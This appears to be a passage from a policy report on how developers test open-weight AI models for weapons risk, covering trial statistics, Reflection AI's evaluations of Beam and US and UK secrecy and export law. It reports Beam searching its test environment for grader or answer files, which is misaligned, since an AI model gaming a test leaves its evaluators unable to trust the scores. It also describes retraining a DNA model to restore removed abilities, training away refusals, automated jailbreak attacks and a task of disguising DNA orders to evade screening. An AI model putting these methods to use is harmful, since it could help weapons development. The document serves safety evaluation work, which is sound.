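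*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, here 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. The difference between the rates is 0.05, which squared is 0.0025. The formula gives about 431 people per group, and a slightly more careful version gives 435. The trial would therefore need 870 people in total, nearly six times as many as Active Site had and 87 times as many as Los Alamos had.

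Hong and colleagues expected to need only about 75 people per group because they planned for a much bigger effect, a rise in the success rate from 19% to 40%. They also used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and would cut the 435 to about 340. Because success turned out to be rare, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

These trials need many participants because success is rare. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 25% to 50% would take only about 58 people per group. An organiser can therefore save money by choosing easier tasks, but if most people succeed without a model, the model cannot help much. The Los Alamos team had this problem with its proinsulin task. It suggests making tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

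The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A METR researcher helped to run the trial. The cost was about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 870 participants would cost nearly $11 million, but the actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR compares the $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and says that people who can organise such a trial are harder to find than the money.

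The trial also needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, a laboratory at the second of four containment levels, and safety officers who watched participants throughout. A university AI group might borrow some of this from its biology department, but a startup would have to rent or build the laboratory. Reflection AI ran its uplift trial for Beam on paper rather than in a laboratory.

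### From a harmless virus to a weapon

Researchers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous virus, because the novices might succeed, or infect someone even if they fail. The Los Alamos team's first criterion for a task is safety. The materials, and anything a participant could plausibly make from them by mistake, must be harmless. Active Site went further by using unrelated materials for each task, so that no one would practise the successive steps of a single dangerous procedure. Chemical trials also need substitute materials, partly because the law restricts who may handle the real agents.

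Somebody then has to judge how well success with a stand-in predicts success with a weapon. Adeno-associated virus is generally simpler to make than influenza, and it can't reproduce on its own. Participants in the trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, avoid attention or join the tasks into one continuous procedure, and the DNA task was easier than real work of that kind. These differences make a real attack harder than the trial, but a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks and might use better models. The judgement needs both a virologist, who can say how much harder one virus is to make than another, and someone who has studied past attacks, who can say whether attackers usually fail at the laboratory work.

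Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tried to quantify this judgement. They asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it is that humans will cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. The forecast risk would therefore rise by less than the fivefold increase in laboratory success, presumably because so much else has to go right for an attacker.

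Before they saw the results, the virologists in the survey expected 30% of novices to succeed without models and 40% with them. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the actual results but still too high. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Still, a small developer that hires a single virologist to interpret a stand-in task could easily get a badly wrong answer.

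### When the developers are biologists

Academic groups that build specialised biology models, which work with DNA or protein sequences instead of English, often have the laboratory and biologists that an AI startup lacks. But they may not know how someone would misuse their model, or have tests that would reveal it.

One example of this problem is Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute built with university researchers. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, then tested them in the laboratory and found 16 that worked. Few AI companies could have run that experiment. To limit misuse, the builders left viruses known to infect humans out of Evo 2's training data. Other researchers later got around this precaution by training the published model further on data from 110 harmful human viruses.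 The retrained model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

Success with bacterial viruses could not have revealed this weakness. To find it, someone has to anticipate how a person who downloads the weights would try to restore the missing ability, and then try that extra training before release. This is a machine-learning experiment, but a biologist who knows which abilities would be dangerous has to choose what to measure.

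Question sets such as VCT can't be used to test biology models, because these models don't answer in words. At the end of 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* found very few public misuse tests for biology models. It recommended adapting tests that developers already use to measure performance. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had done this by comparing a version trained on worrying viral sequences with a version trained without them. Leaving out the sequences made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins held up. The comparison used existing laboratory data, so a group could repeat it without new experiments. Chan and colleagues list some newer tests, including BioRiskEval and GeneBreaker, and recommend also testing models after hostile retraining.

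Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can already handle the first steps of using such tools, so builders who assume that only trained biologists can operate them may be wrong. A biology model that is hard to use today may be easier to use next year as agents improve, even if the model itself does not change.

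### One trial for many releases

A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, not counting preparation. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes a shared trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with cheaper tests for each release in between. Adding a model to a trial already under way costs little. The Los Alamos team similarly suggests that a consortium run large trials, find the points at which models make a difference, and turn those points into a benchmark that anyone can run.

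A small developer doesn't need its own trial if someone has already tested a model that is at least as capable on the steps where novices needed help. Participants in the Active Site trial had OpenAI's o3. If a new 70-billion-parameter model scores below o3 on VCT and is no better than o3 at choosing DNA fragments, the trial is a reason to expect that the new model would give modest uplift at most to a novice using it in the same way.

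The trial provides very little evidence about stronger models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, so the results don't cover GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.1 or other later models. The newer evidence comes mainly from tests without novices at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. That same month, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated an uplift trial with more advanced models as future work. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed at all three core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they made that estimate before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

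It is reasonable to rely on a trial result for six months if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards when the next trial shows a greater risk. METR says its proposal does not work for releases that no one can roll back. People will keep using open weights for years, with better software and perhaps better equipment than any trial participant had. *ABC-Bench* reports that a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. Someone with access to such a robot needs less manual skill than the novices in Boston did.

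An open-weight developer should therefore rely on another trial's result only if its model is clearly weaker than the models tested, by enough to allow for later improvements in tools and users. If its model is stronger than any in a published trial, no published result applies, and waiting for the next shared trial is safer than releasing the weights first.

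## What did one open-weight startup manage to test before release?

Reflection AI released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026 and described its safety tests the following month in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The company got most of its weapons expertise from outside, as a small developer would have to. But Reflection is small only compared with OpenAI or Google, and if money limited what it could test, a university group will be able to test less. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports a $25 billion valuation and computing deals worth $6.3 billion with SpaceX and $1 billion with the cloud provider Nebius. Nvidia has an $800 million stake and was in early talks in October about buying the company or investing more, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. Beam has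 501 billion parameters, and one stage of its training ran for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*.

Reflection rates its models under its own Open Safety Framework, which covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. It rated Beam "Limited" in all four categories. This rating means a model makes no material difference to the threat compared with similar open-weight models, so a very capable model can earn it if those models are equally capable.

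### Tests borrowed from SecureBio

Most of the biological evidence comes from SecureBio's tests. Reflection's engineers ran four knowledge tests, two agent tasks from *ABC-Bench* and the refusal test *BioTIER* on Beam and 12 other open models, three times each. These are the knowledge scores.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Best of 13 models | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 48.5% | 33% | 59.3% | 8th |
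| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 37.9% | 14% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology (VCT-v2, text only) | 52% | 21.1% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 61% | 31% | 61% | 1st |

Beam beat the experts on all four tests, so none of the tests can rule out danger. Its most striking result is 61% on HPCT, about twice the expert reference and the highest score of the 13 models. Ranking first means little, since four other models scored at least 60%, and one percentage point is three answers out of 300 on a test of 100 questions that each model took three times. It matters more that all 13 models beat the experts, with the weakest scoring 48.3%.

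Reflection left out the virology questions that need an image, which make up 172 of the 279 in the test's current version. The 52% score therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the whole test, and it doesn't show whether Beam could help someone who sends it a picture of sick cells.

Beam did worse on the agent tasks on average. The first task is to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 scored attempts, which put it eleventh of 13, although it solved all ten problems at least once. The second task is to disguise a DNA order so that screening software doesn't recognise a dangerous sequence. Beam's average score was 27.9%, but its best attempts at each problem averaged 51.6%, the fifth-highest result.

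For an open-weight model, the best attempt is probably the more useful figure, because someone who runs Beam on their own computers can repeat a task as often as they like without anyone noticing the failures. They would still have to recognise the good attempt, which a novice might not be able to do.

A jury of three other open models graded the attempts at this second task against a marking scheme. Beam often proposed methods that the scheme didn't include, and received little or no credit for them. Reflection attributed the low average score to Beam choosing methods badly and carrying them out inconsistently. That may well be right, but a biologist would also be needed here to judge whether any of the unlisted methods would have worked, because the jury's marks can't show that.

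### A planning trial with 20 people

Reflection also paid for a small uplift trial. An outside provider recruited people with no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Twenty of them finished. Ten used an unreleased version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. None of them knew which model they had. With only the model to help them, they had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus already described in published work.

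Nemesys Insights wrote the marking scheme with two outside specialists who knew the virus. It has 14 indicators, each something a workable plan should include. A plan passes or fails on each indicator, and the specialists gave the more important ones more weight. The indicators make up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depends on how far the plan gets through the stages of the work in the right order.

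The specialists left out several key indicators because a complete list of what a plan needs would help an attacker. A plan could therefore earn full marks and still lack something essential. One specialist marked all the plans, whereas at least four people marked each plan in Amazon's trial.

This approach requires little time from scarce experts. A handful of people wrote the scheme, and Reflection could reuse it for its next model without asking them to start over. The participants spent only 100 hours in total.

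People with Beam scored 0.4 on average, and people with Kimi K3 scored 6.6. The median was zero in both groups, because nine of the ten Beam plans and eight of the ten Kimi plans scored zero. The comparison therefore depends on three people: two with Kimi K3, who scored 56 and about 10, and one with Beam, who scored about 4. Without the person who scored 56, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. If chance alone had decided which group those three people were in, at least two of them would have been in the Kimi group half the time.

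Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and that one participant skews it, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". However, everyone in the trial worked with a model, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift.

The missing group of people without a model matters less for Beam because scores can't go below zero. That group would have averaged at least zero, so Beam's average uplift for these ten people was at most 0.4 points on this scale.

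The conclusion about Kimi K3 is much weaker. One participant with no scientific education used it to write a plan that scored 56. If nobody with that background could have done so with a search engine, then Kimi K3 gave one person in ten a lot of help. An average or a median would not show this, and one capable person may be enough for an attack. But perhaps that participant was unusually good at research and would have done well anyway. A group with only a search engine would have helped to decide between these explanations. The answer also matters for Beam, because Reflection compares Beam with Kimi K3, and Beam could look harmless only because Kimi K3 is already dangerous.

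Ten people are also too few to show that Beam never gives this kind of help. If one novice in ten could write a plan worth 56 points with Beam, a group of ten would still contain no such person about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If one in four could, this would happen about 6% of the time. By the sample-size formula for the laboratory trials, a study would need about 196 people per group to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 20%.

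Refusals may explain some of the difference between the groups. On *BioTIER*, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection doesn't say how often either model refused the participants' requests. If Beam scored lower because it refused more, that difference would disappear once someone trained it to stop refusing.

The trial is decent evidence that people without scientific training get little from Beam, as released, in a single afternoon. It is not evidence about biology graduates, who would know what to ask and could use more of the knowledge behind Beam's 61% score on HPCT. Reflection could have filled the same 20 places with biology students and given half of them a search engine instead of Kimi K3. Fewer would probably have scored zero, so the comparison would have been more informative. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory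 trials for more capable models.

### What the outside firms tested

Reflection hired several firms to test Beam before release, but only the cybersecurity firm Irregular independently assessed a dangerous capability. Irregular used its own private hacking challenges and judged that Beam did not materially change the threat. Nobody outside Reflection did the equivalent for biology or chemistry, although SecureBio had done so in biology for OpenAI's models.

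The outside work on biology and chemistry mostly tested whether Beam would refuse to help. Gray Swan, a security firm, used an automated attacker, a language model trained to get past other models' refusals. The attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the answer earned roughly 70% of the points on a list of required details. Attempts rarely succeeded, and in each field, fewer than half of the scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

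That would be fairly reassuring for a model behind a company's own filters, but anyone who has downloaded Beam can skip the 200 attempts and train away the refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* nevertheless cites outside evaluation as part of its case that Beam adds nothing to the scale, sophistication or accessibility of biological attacks. A test of whether a model refuses can't support a claim about sophistication, which depends on what the model can do.

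Two other firms, Handshake and Mercor, supplied a total of 1,500 hours of red-teaming across 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright violations. Split evenly, that would be about 115 hours per kind of harm, or five times as long as SecureBio's three virologists spent questioning GPT-5.5. But Reflection doesn't say who the testers were, so it is unclear whether they could judge how good Beam's help was. Reflection also used successful attacks from earlier rounds to train Beam, so much of this work served to improve its refusals rather than to test its knowledge.

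### What Reflection's own engineers did

Reflection's engineers did the testing work that requires no biology, much of it carefully. They gave Beam and the comparison models the highest available reasoning effort and room for long answers. They also read records of the agent tasks and noticed that Beam had searched its test environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers, though it found nothing useful. A developer that looked only at the final scores could have missed this behaviour, which might have inflated the results on a less secure system.

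The engineers also built their own refusal test, Iris Safety Evaluations, with 100 conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. People at Handshake, Mercor and Nemesys wrote the conversations. An AI judge decided whether Beam had refused, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 91.5% of a sample of 600 responses. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of the harmful requests about biological weapons and 86.2% of those about chemical weapons. Over 96 hours, Reflection's staff and automated tools also made more than 2,000 attempts to get forbidden answers.

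Reflection reports testing Beam only as released, not a copy deliberately modified to be as dangerous as possible, which is what an attacker would want to use. Refusals had little effect on at least one knowledge test. Beam declined 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. Refusals could matter much more when the request is openly about a weapon. Further training could also add knowledge that the original model lacks, which testing the released version can't measure.

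Refusals are also the main protection Reflection describes against biological misuse. Before training, Reflection filtered duplicates, sexual material and unnecessary personal data out of the training data. For future models, it plans filters aimed at individual harms.

Other open developers have tested modified copies. Forlini considers Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, perhaps the Western company most comparable to Reflection. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines further trained its Inkling models to bring out their worst-case abilities. Four independent organisations also tested the models. The company also examined whether Inkling's ability to handle more than text, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. It concluded, as Reflection did for Beam, that release was unlikely to add material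 risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines is not a small developer either. The Swiss Apertus project is a better guide to what a public research team can do. Its larger model is about a seventh the size of Beam, yet the team ran its weapons tests on copies that no longer refused. A university group can do this without virologists or a budget like Reflection's, so the absence of such a test from Beam's results is harder to excuse.

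In other respects, the Apertus team tested far less, and it left out biological weapons because it judged them too difficult for its assumed attacker. Reflection's results are a reason to doubt that judgement for larger models. Every open model Reflection tested beat the human experts on questions about dangerous pathogens, including some much smaller than Beam, such as GPT-OSS-120B. A 70-billion-parameter model might not, but a team could find out by running the test if SecureBio gave it access.

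### Thin evidence on chemistry

Reflection gave Beam the same rating for chemical weapons as for biological ones, based on much less evidence. Reflection's only test of what Beam knows about chemical weapons was WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions from 2024. Beam scored 62.4%, towards the lower end of the 58.6% to 78.2% range for the models compared. Random guessing would score 25%. Reflection gives no human score, so a developer can't use the result to argue that Beam knows less than a chemist.

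The procedure probably also understates Beam's ability. Reflection followed the benchmark's standard method, in which software presents a question followed by the word "Answer:" and checks which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. Beam therefore couldn't work through the problem first, even though it had just completed an enormous training run that rewarded good reasoning. Its 62.4% score is not an upper limit on its knowledge, though the ranking may still be roughly fair because the other models were tested under the same restriction.

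Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP-Chem couldn't have detected knowledge beyond that level, because its writers left out whatever they thought too sensitive to publish. A model with a thorough knowledge of nerve-agent production might get the same score as one with a good undergraduate's knowledge of chemistry.

Gray Swan's chemical scenarios don't fill the gap, because they tested whether the model would help, and many of Gray Swan's chemistry tasks weren't about chemical weapons. Reflection's breakdown of these tasks adds up to 150, with 85 about chemical weapons, 35 about explosives and 30 about illegal drugs. The 50 scenarios presumably came from this larger collection.

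DualChem, Scale AI's newer chemistry test, came out 12 days after Reflection released Beam's weights. Reflection could still have bought a chemical version of its planning trial, with chemists writing the marking scheme and a new group of novices writing the plans. It would have had the same statistical weaknesses as the original trial, but it would at least have required Beam to put a whole procedure together.

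### No nuclear rating

The Open Safety Framework has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons, so Beam has no rating for either. Reflection included both in the red-teaming by Handshake and Mercor and in its own refusal tests, where Beam refused or redirected 87.8% of the harmful requests. Reflection reports no test of Beam's knowledge of these weapons or of how much Beam could help someone who wanted one.

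The agent version of Iris Safety Evaluations leaves out all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Reflection says that these scenarios are hard to simulate realistically and that tests under the Open Safety Framework cover them. The framework's tests do cover biology and chemistry, but none cover radiological or nuclear risks.

Reflection ran no radiological trial, which could matter because Amazon's trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Government secrecy can't explain the omission, since Amazon is a private company and ran its trial with hired specialists.

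In May 2026, Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. The department was an unusual potential source of help with testing models for nuclear weapons risk, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions no such testing by the department.

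## What does the law stop a private tester from knowing or sharing?

Testing a model on nuclear weapon design is harder than running a radiological trial, because a private company can't legally buy the information needed to check the model's answers. In biology and chemistry, the law mostly doesn't restrict what testers may know, but it limits what they may make and whom they may tell about their results.

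### Information that is secret from the start

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to generate energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

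Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government has to show only that the information fits the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires, not that anyone classified or leaked it.

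Read literally, the definition would cover much of nuclear physics, but the Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presume that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified. An engineer can therefore test a model on textbook physics without much legal worry. But the department can classify a collection of unclassified facts if their selection or completeness adds enough value, so a long answer could be classified even if every fact in it is public.

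A bomb that scatters radioactive caesium is not an atomic weapon and does not use special nuclear material, so most of the information needed to test a model for radiological risk falls outside the definition.

The rules apply to anyone who produces material that might contain Restricted Data, including private companies, but they are less clear about when private work becomes classified. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Department of Energy's classification director rules on it. Yet only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. A startup whose model has produced a worrying answer can't easily tell which rule applies, so the cautious choice is to treat the answer as classified.

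### The magazine that asked for a fact-check

In 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to secret documents and worked from interviews and public sources. The managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

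In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the material had already appeared in scattered public sources, but he found ideas in the article that he could not find elsewhere, and no public account that was as accurate and complete. He also gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant facts and combine them. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

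The magazine then discovered that two secret reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library after officials declassified them by mistake. One contained all three of the ideas the government was trying to protect. In June, the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the injunction. Judge Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles were too speculative to count.

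The injunction didn't last. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

It is fairly clear that information can be Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that the same applies to a language model, which may well be communicating Restricted Data if it combines public facts into instructions for a bomb. They also argue that if anyone can extract the information from a model's published weights, the weights themselves may be secret from the moment training put the information in them. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so in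 that case perhaps only the answers are secret.

That last step is a legal argument by analogy with Morland's article, and other lawyers see obstacles. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the constitutional protection of free speech probably doesn't cover a model's weights. But they would treat a government restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

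The most important disagreement is about the developer's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, the maximum sentence for passing on such data is life in prison if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years if they only have "reason to believe" that others will use it that way. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren more or less inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the danger of the article. By that reasoning, a developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI may already have given prosecutors part of their case. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests, however, that it might be difficult to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used for harm.

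LawAI's view seems right for a developer that has no idea what its model can reveal. It offers less reassurance to one that has tested its model on nuclear weapons questions, seen an alarming answer and released the weights anyway. The law therefore gives small developers a bad reason not to test. Testing itself carries less legal risk, because acquiring Restricted Data is a crime under the neighbouring provision only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and a tester who questions a model in good faith intends neither. The legal difficulty starts when the tester has to decide what to do with the answer.

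### The grading problem

Suppose a tester asks a model for a number that matters in weapon design, gets an answer, and looks for it in public sources. If the number is there, the model has added little to what is already public. If it isn't, the number may be secret or the model may have made it up, and the tester can't tell which.

The law limits what a retired weapons physicist can tell a private tester. The Energy Department forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* also makes it a crime for current and former officials and contractors to tell an unauthorised person something they know, or have reason to believe, is Restricted Data, even if they mean no harm.

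The physicist can't safely say that the number is wrong, either. If she spoke up only about wrong answers, her silence would confirm the right ones. Ruling out wrong numbers also narrows down the right one. Each honest yes or no can halve the remaining possibilities, so ten are enough to pick out one value from 1,024. She therefore has to refuse every time and can't serve as a grader.

Warren's June ruling relied on much the same distinction. He quoted an earlier court's remark that a reporter's guess is quite different from a statement by someone in a position to know. A model's answer resembles the reporter's guess, but if a physicist with a security clearance marked it correct, it would become a statement by someone in a position to know.

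The tester could send the answer to the Energy Department, as the magazine did with Morland's article. The rules require this when someone intends to publish material that might contain Restricted Data. If existing guidance doesn't settle the matter, the classification director has 30 days to say whether the information is already secret and 90 days to classify something new. But those deadlines apply when a government agency's own classification official refers the material, and a startup has no such official. While it waits for a decision, the tester has to protect the material as Secret or higher. Zhang and Henderson point out that a few big companies can settle these questions in private conversations with the government, while smaller developers need a clear procedure.

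A tester without a clearance can still use unclassified physics questions to rule out a weak model, because a model that can't do undergraduate nuclear physics is unlikely to be much help with a bomb. For a strong model, only someone with a clearance can check the answers that would show whether it could help. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* acknowledges that secrecy makes this work difficult for a company acting alone. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess its models.

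### Why a startup can't just get cleared

The Energy Department grants two levels of personal clearance, L and Q. An L clearance gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, the least sensitive. Testers handling unresolved answers at the Secret level would need Q, which involves a fuller background investigation. They would normally have to be US citizens, and would also need an official reason to see the particular information.

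The company also needs its own clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access. Officials then examine the company's management and any foreign ownership or influence, and the company has to store secret material in approved rooms and on approved computers. The government can't clear a volunteer project that has no legal entity, and a Swiss university project like Apertus would fail at the first step.

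The existing permits for access to Restricted Data, which LawAI mentions, wouldn't solve this problem because they are for businesses that need the data for civil uses of atomic energy, such as power generation.

Because the grading is secret, even a cleared startup could not put the marked answers on its website or show them to uncleared engineers. It could learn that its model was dangerous and be unable to tell most of its staff why.

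### Biology is open, but telling a colleague can be an export

No US law makes virology secret in the way the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, describes the Act as the only US statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The government classifies some of its own biodefence work, but a university virologist who has never done such work can mark a model's answers and explain what is wrong with them.

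Biologists hold back dangerous details mostly by choice, as they did in VCT and Reflection's marking scheme. In the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that recombinant DNA might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

The law restricts whom a tester may tell. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents modified for military use.

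Both sets of export rules treat releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Under this "deemed export" rule, an American who shows a model's answer to a Canadian colleague may have exported it to Canada.

Most textbook biology is exempt because both sets of rules exclude information that is already public. Test results often aren't exempt, because a company's confidential findings are unpublished and a model may combine public facts into something that no public source contains. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that an answer to one user doesn't count as published just because the model is open to everyone.

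The same article describes a trial by the Law Reform Institute, a legal research group. With help from an ITAR specialist, the institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably be controlled. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the institute kept the categories private, so the result is weak evidence about biology in particular. Still, it shows that a tester can come across controlled information without much effort.

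Whether a tester needs a licence depends on the information and the recipient's nationality. Under the EAR, a tester can share some biological information without a licence with the 43 members of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. ITAR is stricter, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies often test in a few weeks. A firm that plans ahead can get permission to share information with named people for several years.

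Bloomfield and colleagues also point to a rule against US persons doing anything that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. They think honest testing shouldn't fall under this rule, but the government had not said so when they wrote in December 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for all four kinds of weapon.

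### What this means for volunteers

These rules are hard for an international volunteer project to follow. Suppose an American member gets a detailed, unpublished answer about producing a controlled toxin and posts it in the project's group chat. The American may not need a licence to share it with a member in Toronto, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, but may need one to share it with a member in Johannesburg. Other members may use pseudonyms, so nobody knows which country's rules apply. If the answer concerns an agent modified for military use, the American may need permission even to share it with the member in Toronto.

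Publishing the answer might solve part of the legal problem, since the EAR excludes published information, but it would also give the answer to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

Companies handle export restrictions with what Just Security calls technology control plans, which include screening staff, logging what people ask unreleased models, and limiting who can see the results. A volunteer project could do this on a smaller scale by letting two or three people of known nationality handle the dangerous answers and giving everyone else only the scores. That would probably be sensible even without export law, but fewer people could review the answers, and the project would lose its only toxicologist if she lived in a restricted country.

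A separate question is who may be given the model before release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting a foreigner use a model online is an export, because the user never receives the model. Sending someone the weights is different because the weights are the technology itself. In May 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew a rule that would have put some weights on its control list, and software that is already public is plausibly exempt. An open-weight project may therefore be freer to publish its finished model than to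 send a foreign colleague the most dangerous answers from its safety tests.

### Chemical agents that a trial can't use

Knowledge of chemistry is about as open as knowledge of biology, but the Chemical Weapons Convention limits who can make the most dangerous agents. Its Schedule 1 includes sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use. Member countries may allow production only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no country may have more than one tonne in total. Production must take place in state-approved facilities, except in laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine.

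This system leaves no realistic way to run an experiment in which novices try to make sarin with a model's help. It permits work on defence against chemical weapons, but that work is meant to be done in the approved facilities. The US law that implements the treaty also makes it a crime to knowingly produce a chemical weapon or help someone else do so. A private laboratory trial would therefore have to use a harmless substitute.

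LawAI considers whether releasing a model that is useful for making chemical or biological weapons could itself count as knowingly helping someone make them. It finds no precedent for using these laws to stop the release of a technology with peaceful uses. A developer that tests with reasonable care faces much less legal risk from this theory than from the export rules.

### Britain draws the lines differently

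The United Kingdom has no exact equivalent of Restricted Data. Its Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds current and former officials and government contractors, while narrower laws apply to private individuals. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts sharing non-public information that a person knows to be about nuclear plants and their processes, and later legislation bans disclosing uranium enrichment technology. A London startup's own guesses about weapon design are therefore less clearly secret than a Boston startup's. But if the London startup hired a former British weapons designer to check its guesses, it would face the same grading problem.

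Britain also has no general deemed-export rule, so a British tester can usually discuss a controlled answer with a foreign colleague in the same office. Emailing it to someone abroad can still require a licence. Information that isn't on the control list can also be restricted, because export controls can depend on who will use something and for what, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. British law applies such restrictions even to conversations inside the country if the speaker knows that the information is meant for a weapons programme abroad.

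## What did US nuclear laboratories test that a company could not?

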